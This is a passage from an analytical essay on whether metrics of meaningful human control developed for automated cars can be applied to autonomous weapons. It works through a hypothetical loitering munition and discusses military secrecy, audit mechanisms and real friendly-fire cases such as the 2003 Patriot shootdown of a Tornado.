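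The order of the two intermediate rows is debatable. Rules of engagement are more distal than the commander's intent in that they often come from above the commander and outlast a single operation. But the intent is more distal in that it is more complex and has to be broken down into narrower decisions. The order matters under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample policy, which gives priority to the more distal reason. With the table's order, the wish to stop the rocket fire would override the rule about the hospital.

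No army would accept that, and none has to, because legal authority already settles most such conflicts. A commander normally cannot widen the rules of engagement, and no government policy can authorize an attack on civilians. The military version is therefore easier to use than the original in one respect, because assessors can take the priorities from law and the chain of command and use the scale only to check that they have not forgotten anyone.

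The distal rows can still differ between countries and change over time. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the Geneva group that each state would conduct weapon reviews according to its own obligations. In June 2026, President Trump ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the government had published no new version by late September. If the new directive relaxed the requirements for human judgement, an unchanged munition could get a better tracking score.

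The analogy with traffic fails for enemy soldiers. A cyclist's wish to ride safely counts simply because the cyclist has it. An enemy soldier also wishes not to be hit, but a weapon that responded to this wish would never strike. Humanitarian law requires attackers to respect this wish only in certain circumstances, for example once the soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Since he wants to live just as much before he surrenders as afterwards, the munition would have to track his legal status, which is a fact about the situation rather than his desires. Veluwenkamp's normative reading of "reason" suits this case well.

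Current weapons may be unable to track that status. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The paper mentions civilians and wounded, sick and surrendering fighters.

An object's legal status can also change while its appearance stays the same. The committee gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. If the bus looks the same in the munition's camera image in both cases, better image recognition will not help, because the image does not show how the bus is being used. The committee therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks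 and radars, because their appearance is a much better guide to their legal status.

Letting the law decide whose reasons count has a philosophical drawback, because the tracking condition refers to *moral* reasons. Someone might think that a soldier defending his country against an invasion keeps a moral claim not to be killed, and would therefore count a lawful strike on him as a tracking failure. Scoring against humanitarian law is defensible, but it is a choice about values, like choosing between a policymaker's reasons and a cyclist's.

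### Metric by metric

| Metric | What carries over | What needs a new input | What fails in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task count | Sorting tasks into skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours | The operator's tasks; a substitute for the SAE levels | Using the count as evidence of tracking |
| Evaluation cascade | Ratings of understanding and responsibility | The people; the meaning of "operational control" | Combining one person's understanding with another's responsibility |
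| Control formula | Writing down which reasons count | Every reason, distance and constant | Adding tracking to tracing; lowering the standard over time |
| Trajectory score | Comparing possible actions before choosing one | Whose reasons count, and how to score them | Trading a legal prohibition against other reasons |
| Simulator ratings | Staging silent failures | Trained crews; measures of calling off a strike | Treating a feeling of control as control |

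**Task count.** Heikoop and colleagues could count a driver's skills because the driver-testing authorities had published a list. No public licensing syllabus lists what the operator of a loitering munition must be able to do. The rules are easier to find because humanitarian law treaties are public, though rules of engagement often are not. The count also needs a baseline. For driving, this was manual driving, which every driver in their table had learned, but a loitering munition has no manual version that all its operators once mastered. An assessor could compare its operator with a drone pilot or an artillery observer, but each comparison would give a different set of lost skills.

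The SAE levels need a replacement too. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a scale for weapons that runs from full human control to full autonomy in five steps. He also describes three policies from the researchers Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

- **Boxed autonomy:** a person confines the weapon to an operational box.
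- **Denied autonomy:** a person controls every critical event.
- **Supervised autonomy:** people watch the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary.

The three policies are probably more useful for counting tasks, because the operator has a different job under each. Under boxed autonomy, she has to know what else might enter the box. Under supervised autonomy, she has to notice a mistake and stop it in time, the same rarely practised skill that drivers need in level 3 cars.

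**Control formula.** Very little of Calvert and Mecacci's formula can be reused for a weapon. It measures safety by the gap between a car and a cyclist, which has no equivalent for a weapon meant to hit its target. Worse, the simulated car accepts less safety the longer it waits. A munition built on the same rule would require a confident identification when it arrived over the area but accept a doubtful one as its battery ran down.

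The learning terms do not fit either. "Knowledge" rises with the number of encounters, but a munition that destroys itself when it strikes has only one. Its makers could pool the experience of many munitions, but then each of the formula's "bad experiences" might be a civilian's death. The sum also lets good tracking compensate for absent tracing, so an accurate weapon that nobody understood could score well.

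**Trajectory score.** Suryana and colleagues compare a car's possible paths by a weighted average of how well each suits the people involved. Suppose a munition could strike a bus full of civilians or wait, and an assessor scored both options for the commander, the operator and humanitarian law:

| Option | Commander | Operator | Humanitarian law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
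| Wait | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the munition strikes. A designer could increase the weight given to the law until the munition waits, but then compliance with a prohibition would depend on a setting. A better design would remove the unlawful options first and compare only the rest.

The legal rule of proportionality does call for a comparison. The civilian harm expected from an attack on a military target must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law provides no common unit for the two, so anyone setting weights would have to judge in advance how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, without having seen the attacks in question.

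The supervision layer transfers better because it reacts to the lowest score rather than an average. A munition could break off the attack when the score for any legal condition fell below its threshold. This would have to happen before the strike, because an explosion, unlike a car's drift out of its lane, cannot be corrected afterwards.

*CARE-Drive*'s method of changing one fact in a scene and checking whether the decision changes is a more promising way to measure tracking than either formula. Researchers would need military scenes in place of the cyclist. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR catalogue, describes realistic situations in which forces might use such weapons. Its scenarios come with questions to support states' own legal analysis, so researchers would still have to find lawyers to supply the reference answers,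 and the lawyers might disagree as much as the traffic experts did.

**Simulator ratings.** George and colleagues made a car steer at a motorcyclist without warning. The equivalent for a weapon would be a simulated munition that selects the wrong object without alerting the operator. Researchers could record whether the operator calls off the strike in time. They would also need trials in which the target is lawful, because otherwise an operator who called off every strike would get a perfect score.

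The questionnaire is less useful, since an operator can feel in control of a weapon she misunderstands. A quiz like the one Verhagen and colleagues used for the firefighting robot would be better. Designers, lawyers and commanders do not take part in simulator tests, but they can all answer the same questions about when the weapon fails. Their answers would be firmer evidence for the evaluation cascade than an assessor's impression.

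### Rating a loitering munition

A hypothetical munition circles over an area of 25 square kilometres for up to 40 minutes, searching for rocket launchers. It selects a target by itself and dives at it. The operator sees its camera picture and can call off the strike until ten seconds before impact. The munition's software sometimes mistakes farm machinery under camouflage netting for a launcher, and it does not signal any uncertainty.

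Four people matter. The designer knows all about the netting problem but regards the use of the weapon as the army's business. The legal reviewer read a summary of the tests and sees her approval as one safeguard among several. The commander fully accepts responsibility for the attack but knows the munition only from a short briefing. The operator has never heard of the netting problem and thinks that the munition's choices are partly somebody else's responsibility. An assessor gives them these ratings from 0 to 5:

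| Aspect | Designer | Legal reviewer | Commander | Operator | Highest | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: involvement in the use | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C: understanding | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| D: moral responsibility | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Lower of C and D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |

As published, the cascade gives 4 out of 5. It combines the designer's understanding with the commander's sense of responsibility, though the two may never have met. Person by person, the highest result for understanding and responsibility together is 3, so the final score is

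min {4, 5, 3} = 3.

The score of 3 comes from the legal reviewer, who finished her work before the munition reached the unit. Without her, the score would be 2. The person who orders the attack and the person who supervises it each score 2 because they don't understand the weapon well enough.

The person-by-person score gives the assessor something to act on. Suppose the designer briefs the commander on the netting problem, and the commander's rating for understanding rises from 2 to 4. The person-by-person score rises from 3 to 4. The published score stays at 4 because the designer's 5 already counted, so an army relying on that score would have no reason to hold the briefing.

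Even the corrected score is a poor guide to which remedy is best. Persuading the designer to take more responsibility, from 2 to 4, would also raise the total to 4, although nobody near the battlefield would know any more than before. Briefing the operator would leave the total at 3, because her responsibility rating would still be 3. But only she can call off the dive, and she can hardly do so for a reason she does not know. The individual columns are therefore more informative than either total.

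If the operator had no link to the munition after launch, aspect A would cause the same problem as it does for a driverless shuttle. Counting only control during the flight would give the weapon 0, although few people would say gunners lack meaningful control over ordinary artillery shells, which nobody can steer or recall either. Counting the launch would give almost every weapon a high rating. A better approach would be to leave aspect A out of the tracing score and state separately whether anybody can stop the weapon, and until when. This would also fit what Türkiye told the Geneva group, that control should not mean constant direct control in every phase.

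The assessor needs a tracking test with matched scenes to find out whether the munition would avoid attacking a farm, because none of these ratings measures that. Suppose the munition attacks in 38 of 40 scenes with a launcher under netting, and in 12 of 40 otherwise identical scenes with a farm machine in place of the launcher. It attacks 95% of the launchers, but also 30% of the farm machines. Better briefings could raise the tracing score to 5 without changing either percentage, although a well-informed operator might call off some of the 12 attacks.

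### The operator and everyone else

Choosing these four people required judgement, and a general framework might help an assessor make that choice. To develop one that would work in any field, Calvert reviewed research on defence, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. Most of them, such as the distinction between distal and proximal influence, are familiar from the work on cars. Redundancy, which means having a backup for when a person or component fails, is new to the theory.

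His framework arranges people and organisations in three levels around the technology:

1. the technology and its user, with a remote supervisor at the edge of this level;
2. designers and manufacturers, user training, and the environment in which the technology operates;
3. government, regulators and society.

To adapt the framework, a team identifies the constraints of its field and maps the principles onto them. It then adds the field's decision procedures and the points where a person must intervene, and finally checks the result with the people concerned. Calvert gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a physician approves the software's conclusion before treatment.

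The result is a diagram of who influences what, not a score. Calvert says that attempts to quantify control appear to be very specific to each field, and that the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing because somebody still has to define and validate the relevant reasons. For the munition, that is the hardest part. Civilians and enemy soldiers both count as "external agents" in the environment, and the framework does not specify that the munition must treat them differently. The last step is also difficult, because an army can hardly consult the people who live where it may one day fight.

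Calvert's main criticism of earlier work on weapons concerns a framework that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposed in 2022. As Calvert describes it, the framework centers on the system and its operational environment, and connects both to the operator. Calvert finds the lack of other people "striking", because many others can influence a weapon, and notes that society and government are missing too. He believes Kwik left them out deliberately.

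One argument for Kwik's focus on the operator is that she may be the last person able to prevent an unlawful strike, and a framework that includes everybody can make it easy to overlook her. But the cause of a problem often lies elsewhere. If the assessor had rated only the operator of the invented munition, the score would have been 2 and would not have shown that the designer knew exactly what the operator needed to know.

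Merel Ekelhof's 2019 account starts from how armed forces make decisions. In Calvert's summary, she argues that control is distributed across military decision-making, so a person can exercise it without a direct link to the weapon. Somebody who restricts the area of an attack limits what the munition can do, just as somebody watching its camera does. She also warns that abstract concepts "are of little use" if they ignore the operational context.

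Calvert cites her in support of his framework, but her warning applies to it too. His three levels, as he describes them, include the user, the manufacturer and the government, but nobody who gives the user orders. For any weapon, a team would have to add the commander, the staff who choose targets and the lawyers who advise them. The framework allows such additions, but a team that used the levels as described would miss the person who decides on the attack.

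The munition example also shows a risk of distributed control, which is that each person may do their own part properly and trust that somebody else has dealt with the rest. Calvert, drawing on Ekelhof, notes that operations depend on trust between operators, their superiors and their systems, but that trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control over it. This arrangement scores well under the published cascade. An assessor who accepts Ekelhof's description should therefore rate the handovers as well as the people, for example by checking whether the designer's knowledge of the netting problem ever reached the operator.

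Some researchers would avoid the issue by certifying the weapon. The engineer Mary Cummings argues that people make mistakes with automation and that systems should be certified to take over tasks they do better than people. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control because a person has to grant it. Calvert is right about the certifier's role but does not answer Cummings's point about performance. If the munition confused farm machinery with launchers less often than human observers do, that would be a good reason to use it, but the tracing score would not reflect it.

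Diplomats have also considered control by more than one person. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, responds to draft wording about a "chain of human command and control". Governments are discussing a standard of "context appropriate human judgment and control", in the words of the March 2026 draft quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), and the text before the experts in September still referred to control and human judgement. However, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), states at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content is unclear and whose legal status is unsettled. An assessor who scored the munition today would therefore have no internationally agreed threshold to apply.

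## What military secrecy would withhold

The loitering munition was easy to rate because it was fictional. To rate a real one, an assessor would need test results, training records, orders and interviews, and the armed forces or their suppliers control nearly all of these.

### Who can see the inputs

The metrics draw on much the same material. A task count needs training standards and rules, while the evaluation cascade needs training records and interviews with everyone in the chain. A tracking test needs access to the software's behaviour and to the orders that determine how the weapon should behave. Logs and incident reports help check the results against real use.

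| Input | Who can see it for a car | Who can see it for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The manufacturer; authorities after some crashes | The armed forces; sometimes the supplier |
| Software behaviour | Anyone with access to the car, though only the manufacturer sees the code | The supplier and military testers |
| Training records | The driving syllabus is public; hardly anyone records how drivers learned the automation | The armed forces |
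| Orders | Traffic law and the owner's manual are public | Treaties are public; rules of engagement and commanders' orders usually are not |
| Interviews | Researchers can recruit drivers freely; engineers may need their employer's permission | Researchers usually need the ministry's or supplier's permission |
| Incident reports | Authorities, and partly the public | The armed forces, and the public when they choose to release something |

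The second row may matter most, because university laboratories can buy cars but not loitering munitions. *CARE-Drive* tested language models without seeing inside them, and someone with a test track could do the same to a car by varying one fact in a scene and watching how the car responds. Suryana and colleagues recruited many of their Tesla drivers through Reddit and Facebook, but soldiers who described a loitering munition to researchers they met that way might be committing an offence.

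### Driving is only partly open

In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order in 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with level 2 assistance or more advanced automation. According to NHTSA, the third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report some crashes within five days of learning of them, and other crashes of automated driving systems monthly. NHTSA calls these reports a primary source of information about possible defects. In 2026 it proposed extending and modifying the reporting, and Consumer Reports (2026) commented on the proposal in May.

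NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can withhold some details as confidential business information. Tesla, for example, long withheld its descriptions of what happened. Without a description, an assessor might learn that a car hit a cyclist but not whether the car had detected her, and so could not tell why tracking failed. The order also covers only crashes, so the data leave out cars that brake for nonexistent obstacles without crashing.

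Some published entries are wrong. NHTSA explains that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported level 2 assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse. This error is serious for tracing, because an assessor who trusted the label could rate somebody on a duty to supervise that they never had.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the car to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The system records when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to establish whether the driver or the automation was supposed to be driving at a given time, but they do not show what the driver understood or why the software acted as it did.

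In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The drafters of one of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, were still amending its data recording specifications in the final version, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that follows vehicle regulation. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026 because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object.

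The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, under a separate treaty that includes the United States. Its main requirements for manufacturers include a documented case that the system is safe and monitoring after it goes on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, expects the monitoring and DSSAD provisions to give public bodies unprecedented access to data (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). That would help regulators more than outside researchers, who would still depend on what the regulators or manufacturers chose to share.

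### What states publish about their weapons

The treaty that requires weapon reviews does not require states to publish them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) compiled national review procedures and noted that only "a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal mechanism. Its compendium covers nine countries: the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Sweden, Norway, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States has not.

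These nine descriptions, like the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*, cover procedures rather than verdicts on particular weapons. *UK weapon reviews* explains that serving military lawyers conduct the British reviews. An assessor could learn from it whom to rate, but not whether the lawyer who approved a munition knew that it confused farm machinery with rocket launchers.

Even the calls for openness have mostly been limited to procedures. The campaign group Article 36 observed this in 2016, when the Red Cross was encouraging states to share what they had learned from reviewing existing weapons with autonomous functions. The Netherlands and Switzerland explained the review process in a joint paper the following year and urged states to exchange experiences. The Netherlands repeated the call in 2020, according to the *AWS Legal Review Series* from the Lieber Institute, a research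 centre at the US military academy.

Armed forces usually classify their rules of engagement too, because an enemy who knew them could work out how close to come without drawing fire. The American standing rules are a secret document with some unclassified parts. States can disclose more afterwards. The British Iraq Fatalities Investigation, which examined deaths during the Iraq war, included a summary of the rules of engagement in its published report. But a summary written years later cannot help someone who has to score a weapon before its use.

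### Six pages on a downed Tornado

A released investigation shows how much an outsider can do with official findings. On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry in six pages.

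| Input | What the summary contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software behaviour | The classification criteria were "very broad" because they covered missiles from around the world | The criteria |
| Orders | The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft | The rules |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | The syllabus and the crew's records |
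| Logs | The aircraft did not answer an electronic identification request; the crew had about a minute to decide | The recorded data |
| Interviews | British and American witnesses gave statements | The statements |

This is enough to judge tracking in the case. Everyone on the coalition side had a strong reason not to shoot down the Tornado, and the Patriot system and its crew did not respond to that reason. The inquiry also describes the contrasting cases that tracking requires. An encrypted reply from the aircraft's identification equipment would have prevented the engagement, and a short delay probably would have too, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The system was responding to a radio reply and a flight path, which usually indicate whether an aircraft is friendly but did not that night.

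Tracing is much harder to judge. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without a direct link to its headquarters, but the crew made the decision to fire. They had followed their rules and completed their training, but that training had not concentrated on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms, which suggests a fairly low rating for understanding. An assessor would have to leave most of the cascade blank because the summary leaves out who chose the broad criteria, whether the crew knew how broad they were, and whether anyone accepted responsibility for the choice.

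DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item, attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and reports that the crew followed procedures. The British inquiry agreed on both points but also counted the criteria, the rules, the training and several other matters as contributory factors. Someone who read only the American public account might conclude that the main problem was in the Tornado.

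The British board saw far more than six pages. It had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, and it recommended sending its full report to the American investigators. The material for a better assessment therefore existed, but secrecy determined who could carry one out.

### Scores that outsiders cannot check

An army can still calculate a score when it keeps information secret from the public. Its own assessor may have every log and order, and secrecy does not make the score less accurate, but outsiders cannot tell whether the score is correct or inflated.

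Partial disclosure can sometimes narrow the range of possible scores. Suppose a court case reveals the ratings of the commander and the operator of the invented munition, while the ministry keeps those of the designer and the legal reviewer secret. The commander and the operator each score 2 for understanding and responsibility together. Under the corrected cascade, the withheld ratings can only raise the final score, so it is at least 2. It is at most 4 because operational control limits it. A critic can therefore establish a minimum score but cannot prove that control is poor, because the ministry can always reply that someone whose rating is secret understands the weapon perfectly.

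Redacting a report has a similar effect. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighter jets in the Red Sea and shot one down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later, with many of its conclusions redacted. The Navy also removed the names of those responsible and any punishments. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. The measures may have been appropriate, but an outside assessor lacks the evidence of who accepted responsibility for what.

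The Navy's short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is even more selective. It lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the failures of the ship's identification system and data link, which the investigation documents at length. An assessor who had only the summary would look only for human causes.

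### Secrets inside the chain

Secrecy between units, contractors and allies does more damage because it can stop assessors from calculating the metrics at all. To rate how well a commander understands a weapon, an assessor has to know how the weapon behaves. If the munition's supplier withholds its test results, she may never learn that camouflage netting confuses the software. In that case, she should leave the commander's rating for understanding blank.

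If she fills it in anyway, the score is likely to be too high. The commander remembers everything from his briefing, so she gives him a 4 instead of the 2 he deserves. He accepts full responsibility, and the secrecy raises the weapon's corrected final score from 3 to 4 even though he knows no more than before.

Secrecy can also lower tracing directly. On the most generous reading of the tracing condition, a driver who has never opened the manual in the glove compartment is still "in a position to understand" the car, because she could read it. If a secrecy rule keeps a weapon's limits from its operators, they fail the condition even on that reading, because they aren't allowed to open the manual.

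There is, unsurprisingly, little public evidence that classification has had this effect, but the Gettysburg case is good evidence of what missing information does. Several members of the crew knew that the ship's identification system often failed. According to The War Zone, nobody had reported the failures properly, and the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the system was not working. The Navy later found related software problems on other ships. The cause was poor communication rather than classification, but either would have left the people who had to decide without that information. Classification would have made the problem harder to fix, because a sailor can at least mention a fault that is not secret.

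Secrecy between allies is a further barrier. In 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Stored explosives blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government told parliament that the strike was part of a coalition campaign under American operational leadership. The official inquiry by the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025) devotes a chapter to intelligence sharing, including how the Dutch handled intelligence from the Five Eyes, an English-speaking alliance to which the Netherlands does not belong. It also examines the "red card holder", a national officer who can refuse a mission on behalf of his country. This officer has the authority he needs, but he may be unable to use it well if an ally withholds the intelligence behind a target. Without that intelligence, an assessor from his own country would also have difficulty rating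 him.

### Checking without publishing

One remedy is to give independent assessors clearance to see everything and have them publish only what is safe. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, works roughly this way. In November 2020, it issued a classified report on a system that shares radar data between ships and aircraft, and it also described the tests in its public annual report. The Navy had failed to collect data on board the aircraft in two test events, flown targets at the wrong altitude and used the wrong identification mode. As a result, the office could not determine whether the system was effective. The published details are useful and rather embarrassing, but an enemy would learn little from them about how to defeat the system.

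The same arrangement would suit the cascade, although such an office does not rate anyone's sense of responsibility. The main drawback is that the public has to trust assessors whom the government has cleared and could replace. It would help if two teams rated the same weapons separately and the ministry published how far they agreed, for instance as Cohen's kappa, without revealing the ratings. A kappa from a handful of weapons would be imprecise, and the second team would cost as much as the first.

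A ministry could also publish its method and keep the scores secret. Britain and the other countries in SIPRI's compendium already do something similar for weapon reviews. Some of a metric's faults can be found from the method alone. For example, anyone can see that the published cascade combines one person's understanding with another's responsibility, without knowing how any car or weapon scored. But outsiders could not tell whether an assessor had applied a good method too leniently.

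A military has fair reasons to withhold the scores themselves, especially for tracking. An enemy who learned that the munition attacks 30% of farm machines under netting could park old tractors as decoys. Tracing scores are less sensitive. A low rating for the operator's understanding shows that she needs a better briefing, but not what it should contain. A ministry could reasonably publish the tracing scores and restrict the tracking results to cleared readers.

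Tamper-evident logs address a different worry, that somebody will change the record after an incident. For each entry, the software calculates a short code called a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Altering an old entry in a hash-chained log changes its hash and all the later ones. If the army regularly deposits the latest hash with a parliamentary auditor, it cannot rewrite the earlier log without detection, and the auditor learns nothing secret from the hash.

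An army could commit itself to its ratings in the same way, by depositing a hash of the rating sheet before it uses the weapon. It would need to add a long random number to the sheet and keep that number secret. Otherwise, someone could recover the ratings by trying every combination until one matched the hash. Four people rated from 0 to 5 on four aspects allow 6¹⁶ combinations, or about 2.8 trillion, which a single modern graphics card could try in minutes.

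The technique is cheap, but no state appears to have announced using it to assess control over weapons. It proves only that nobody changed the record, not that the record was accurate when it was made, and it cannot restore a log that a unit lost in battle.

### Audit by parliaments and inspectors

States have more experience with official audits, and the results are mixed. The Dutch inquiry into Hawija had independent members, searched archives and interviewed people in the Netherlands and abroad. The Ministry of Defence received the report in January 2025 and shared the findings with parliament the same day (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The inquiry shows that outsiders can examine rules of engagement and allied intelligence procedures and still publish a long report. But it took more than four years, and the report appeared almost a decade after the strike.

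The inquiry was necessary partly because ordinary oversight had failed. It found that the former defence minister had repeatedly misinformed parliament (Dutch News, *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija*, 2025). A parliamentary committee that receives its ratings from the ministry could be misinformed in the same way, so it would need the right to see the underlying documents.

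Military secrecy often delays the release of evidence. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* examined several friendly-fire inquiries from 2003. The inquiry into an attack on a Royal Marines landing craft finished within the year, but the public had to wait another 26 months to see it. After a delay that long, the crews may have moved on and the manufacturer may have replaced the software, in which case a score based on the report would describe a system that no longer existed.

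Governments can also withhold a report. A strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. The American commander for the region told reporters in May that the investigation was almost finished, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). In July, senators demanded the full, unredacted report in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

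Inspectors general work inside the armed forces or the defence ministry but separately from the units they examine, which gives them better access. The Naval Inspector General's *Alleged Vulnerabilities of the Kinetic Integrated Low-Cost Software Integrated Tactical Combat Handheld* (2018) is a redacted investigation of a handheld app for directing strikes. It began with a request from the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. Such an audit can start from a specific concern about software and reach the people who can answer it. But it depends on someone raising the concern, and a metric should cover weapons that nobody has complained about.

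For weapons that a force already uses, the most practical combination is probably a published method, two cleared teams and an auditor with access to their files. It would do little about secrets inside the chain, because the assessors could discover that an operator doesn't know about a fault and still have no power to tell her. The remedy for that is to disclose a weapon's known limits to whoever receives it. One sentence in a briefing could tell an operator that netting confuses a munition, without revealing its code or full test results. The sentence might leak, but the enemy may learn about the netting anyway after a few strikes, possibly before an operator who hasn't been told.

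## What combat conditions would do to the measurements

In a war, some of the data an assessor needs are never produced, so even full clearance would not let her see them. The driving metrics assume that similar situations recur, that the operational design domain stays roughly the same, that other people mostly follow shared rules, that somebody can step in, and that people find out afterwards what happened. Combat weakens all of these assumptions. The best-documented evidence concerns the Patriot system, which shot down a US Navy jet as well as the British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. More recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming has pushed both sides towards drones that guide themselves to a target.

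### Eleven engagements or 41,000 flights

In Calvert and Mecacci's control formula, capacity is the share of encounters that went well. Their simulated car met the same cyclist 200 times, so the share was easy to calculate. For Patriot, the share depends on what counts as an encounter.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by American units. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the Navy's F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Capacity was therefore 0.82, the share of engagements in which the target was correct. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If every flight counts as an encounter, capacity exceeds 0.9999. This figure is closer to the risk a pilot faced,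 although not every flight passed near a battery.

Eleven engagements is also a very small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistaken launches would run from 2% to 52%. They were probably not independent, since the crews had similar software and training.

Collecting more data does not help much if the enemy adapts in the meantime. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their target-recognition software as Russian decoys and camouflage change, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews. Suppose a drone chose correctly in 90 of its first 100 attacks, and a new decoy then fools it in 5 of the next 10. Capacity falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 and the formula's knowledge term rises slightly, although the drone now gets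 half its attacks wrong.

Using only the last ten attacks would reveal the problem, but ten attacks are about as weak a basis for a score as Patriot's eleven. It seems right to restart the count whenever the software or the enemy's tactics change, but an assessor who did so in Ukraine would always be short of data.

### The enemy chooses the conditions

A carmaker can limit a lane-keeping system's operational design domain to dry motorways. Armed forces have less control over theirs, partly because an enemy can change the conditions in response. The Defense Science Board said Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, Patriot operators faced nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

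A tracking test with matched scenes could easily miss this problem. Suppose a system recognised every missile and 99.9% of friendly aircraft, an excellent result in a test with equal numbers of each. Among 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, it would produce 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The real Patriot batteries did better than this hypothetical system. The error rates are the same in both settings, and only the mix differs. Tracking scores should therefore list the two error rates separately, so that a commander can apply them to the expected mix. In a war, the enemy can change that mix by using decoys.

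Jamming can also expose a weapon to conditions it wasn't tested in. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies. CSIS reports that these requirements suited Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming, but that Russian jammers cut the drones' links in Ukraine. A rating for operational control from a test range without jamming would have been correct there but badly wrong at the front. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, so an operator's control may depend on whether a neighbouring unit has its jammer on.

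Of the metrics, FeAR, which measures causal responsibility, relies most heavily on shared rules. It compares what a road user did with the move that norms lead others to expect. In combat there may be no such move, and without it the formula lacks one of its two inputs and gives no score. An enemy who knows what the other side expects can also use that expectation to set a trap. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, mention adversaries who use human shields or hide weapons in hospitals and places of worship.

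Flying at the published speed and height for returning aircraft did not protect the Tornado either. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that it might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The coalition also had procedures for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the Tornado's equipment probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, so the crew would not have known to use them. A tracking test of the battery would have missed this silent failure outside the weapon if every friendly aircraft in the test answered the identification request correctly.

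### How long can anyone intervene?

The evaluation cascade starts with a rating for operational control, which jamming can change during a flight. In the systems CSIS describes, a pilot flies a drone to the target area, selects a target on the screen and hands over to the software for the final approach. The software can typically lock on from about a kilometre away, and small Russian jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres. At least one system lets the pilot make slight corrections while the link lasts.

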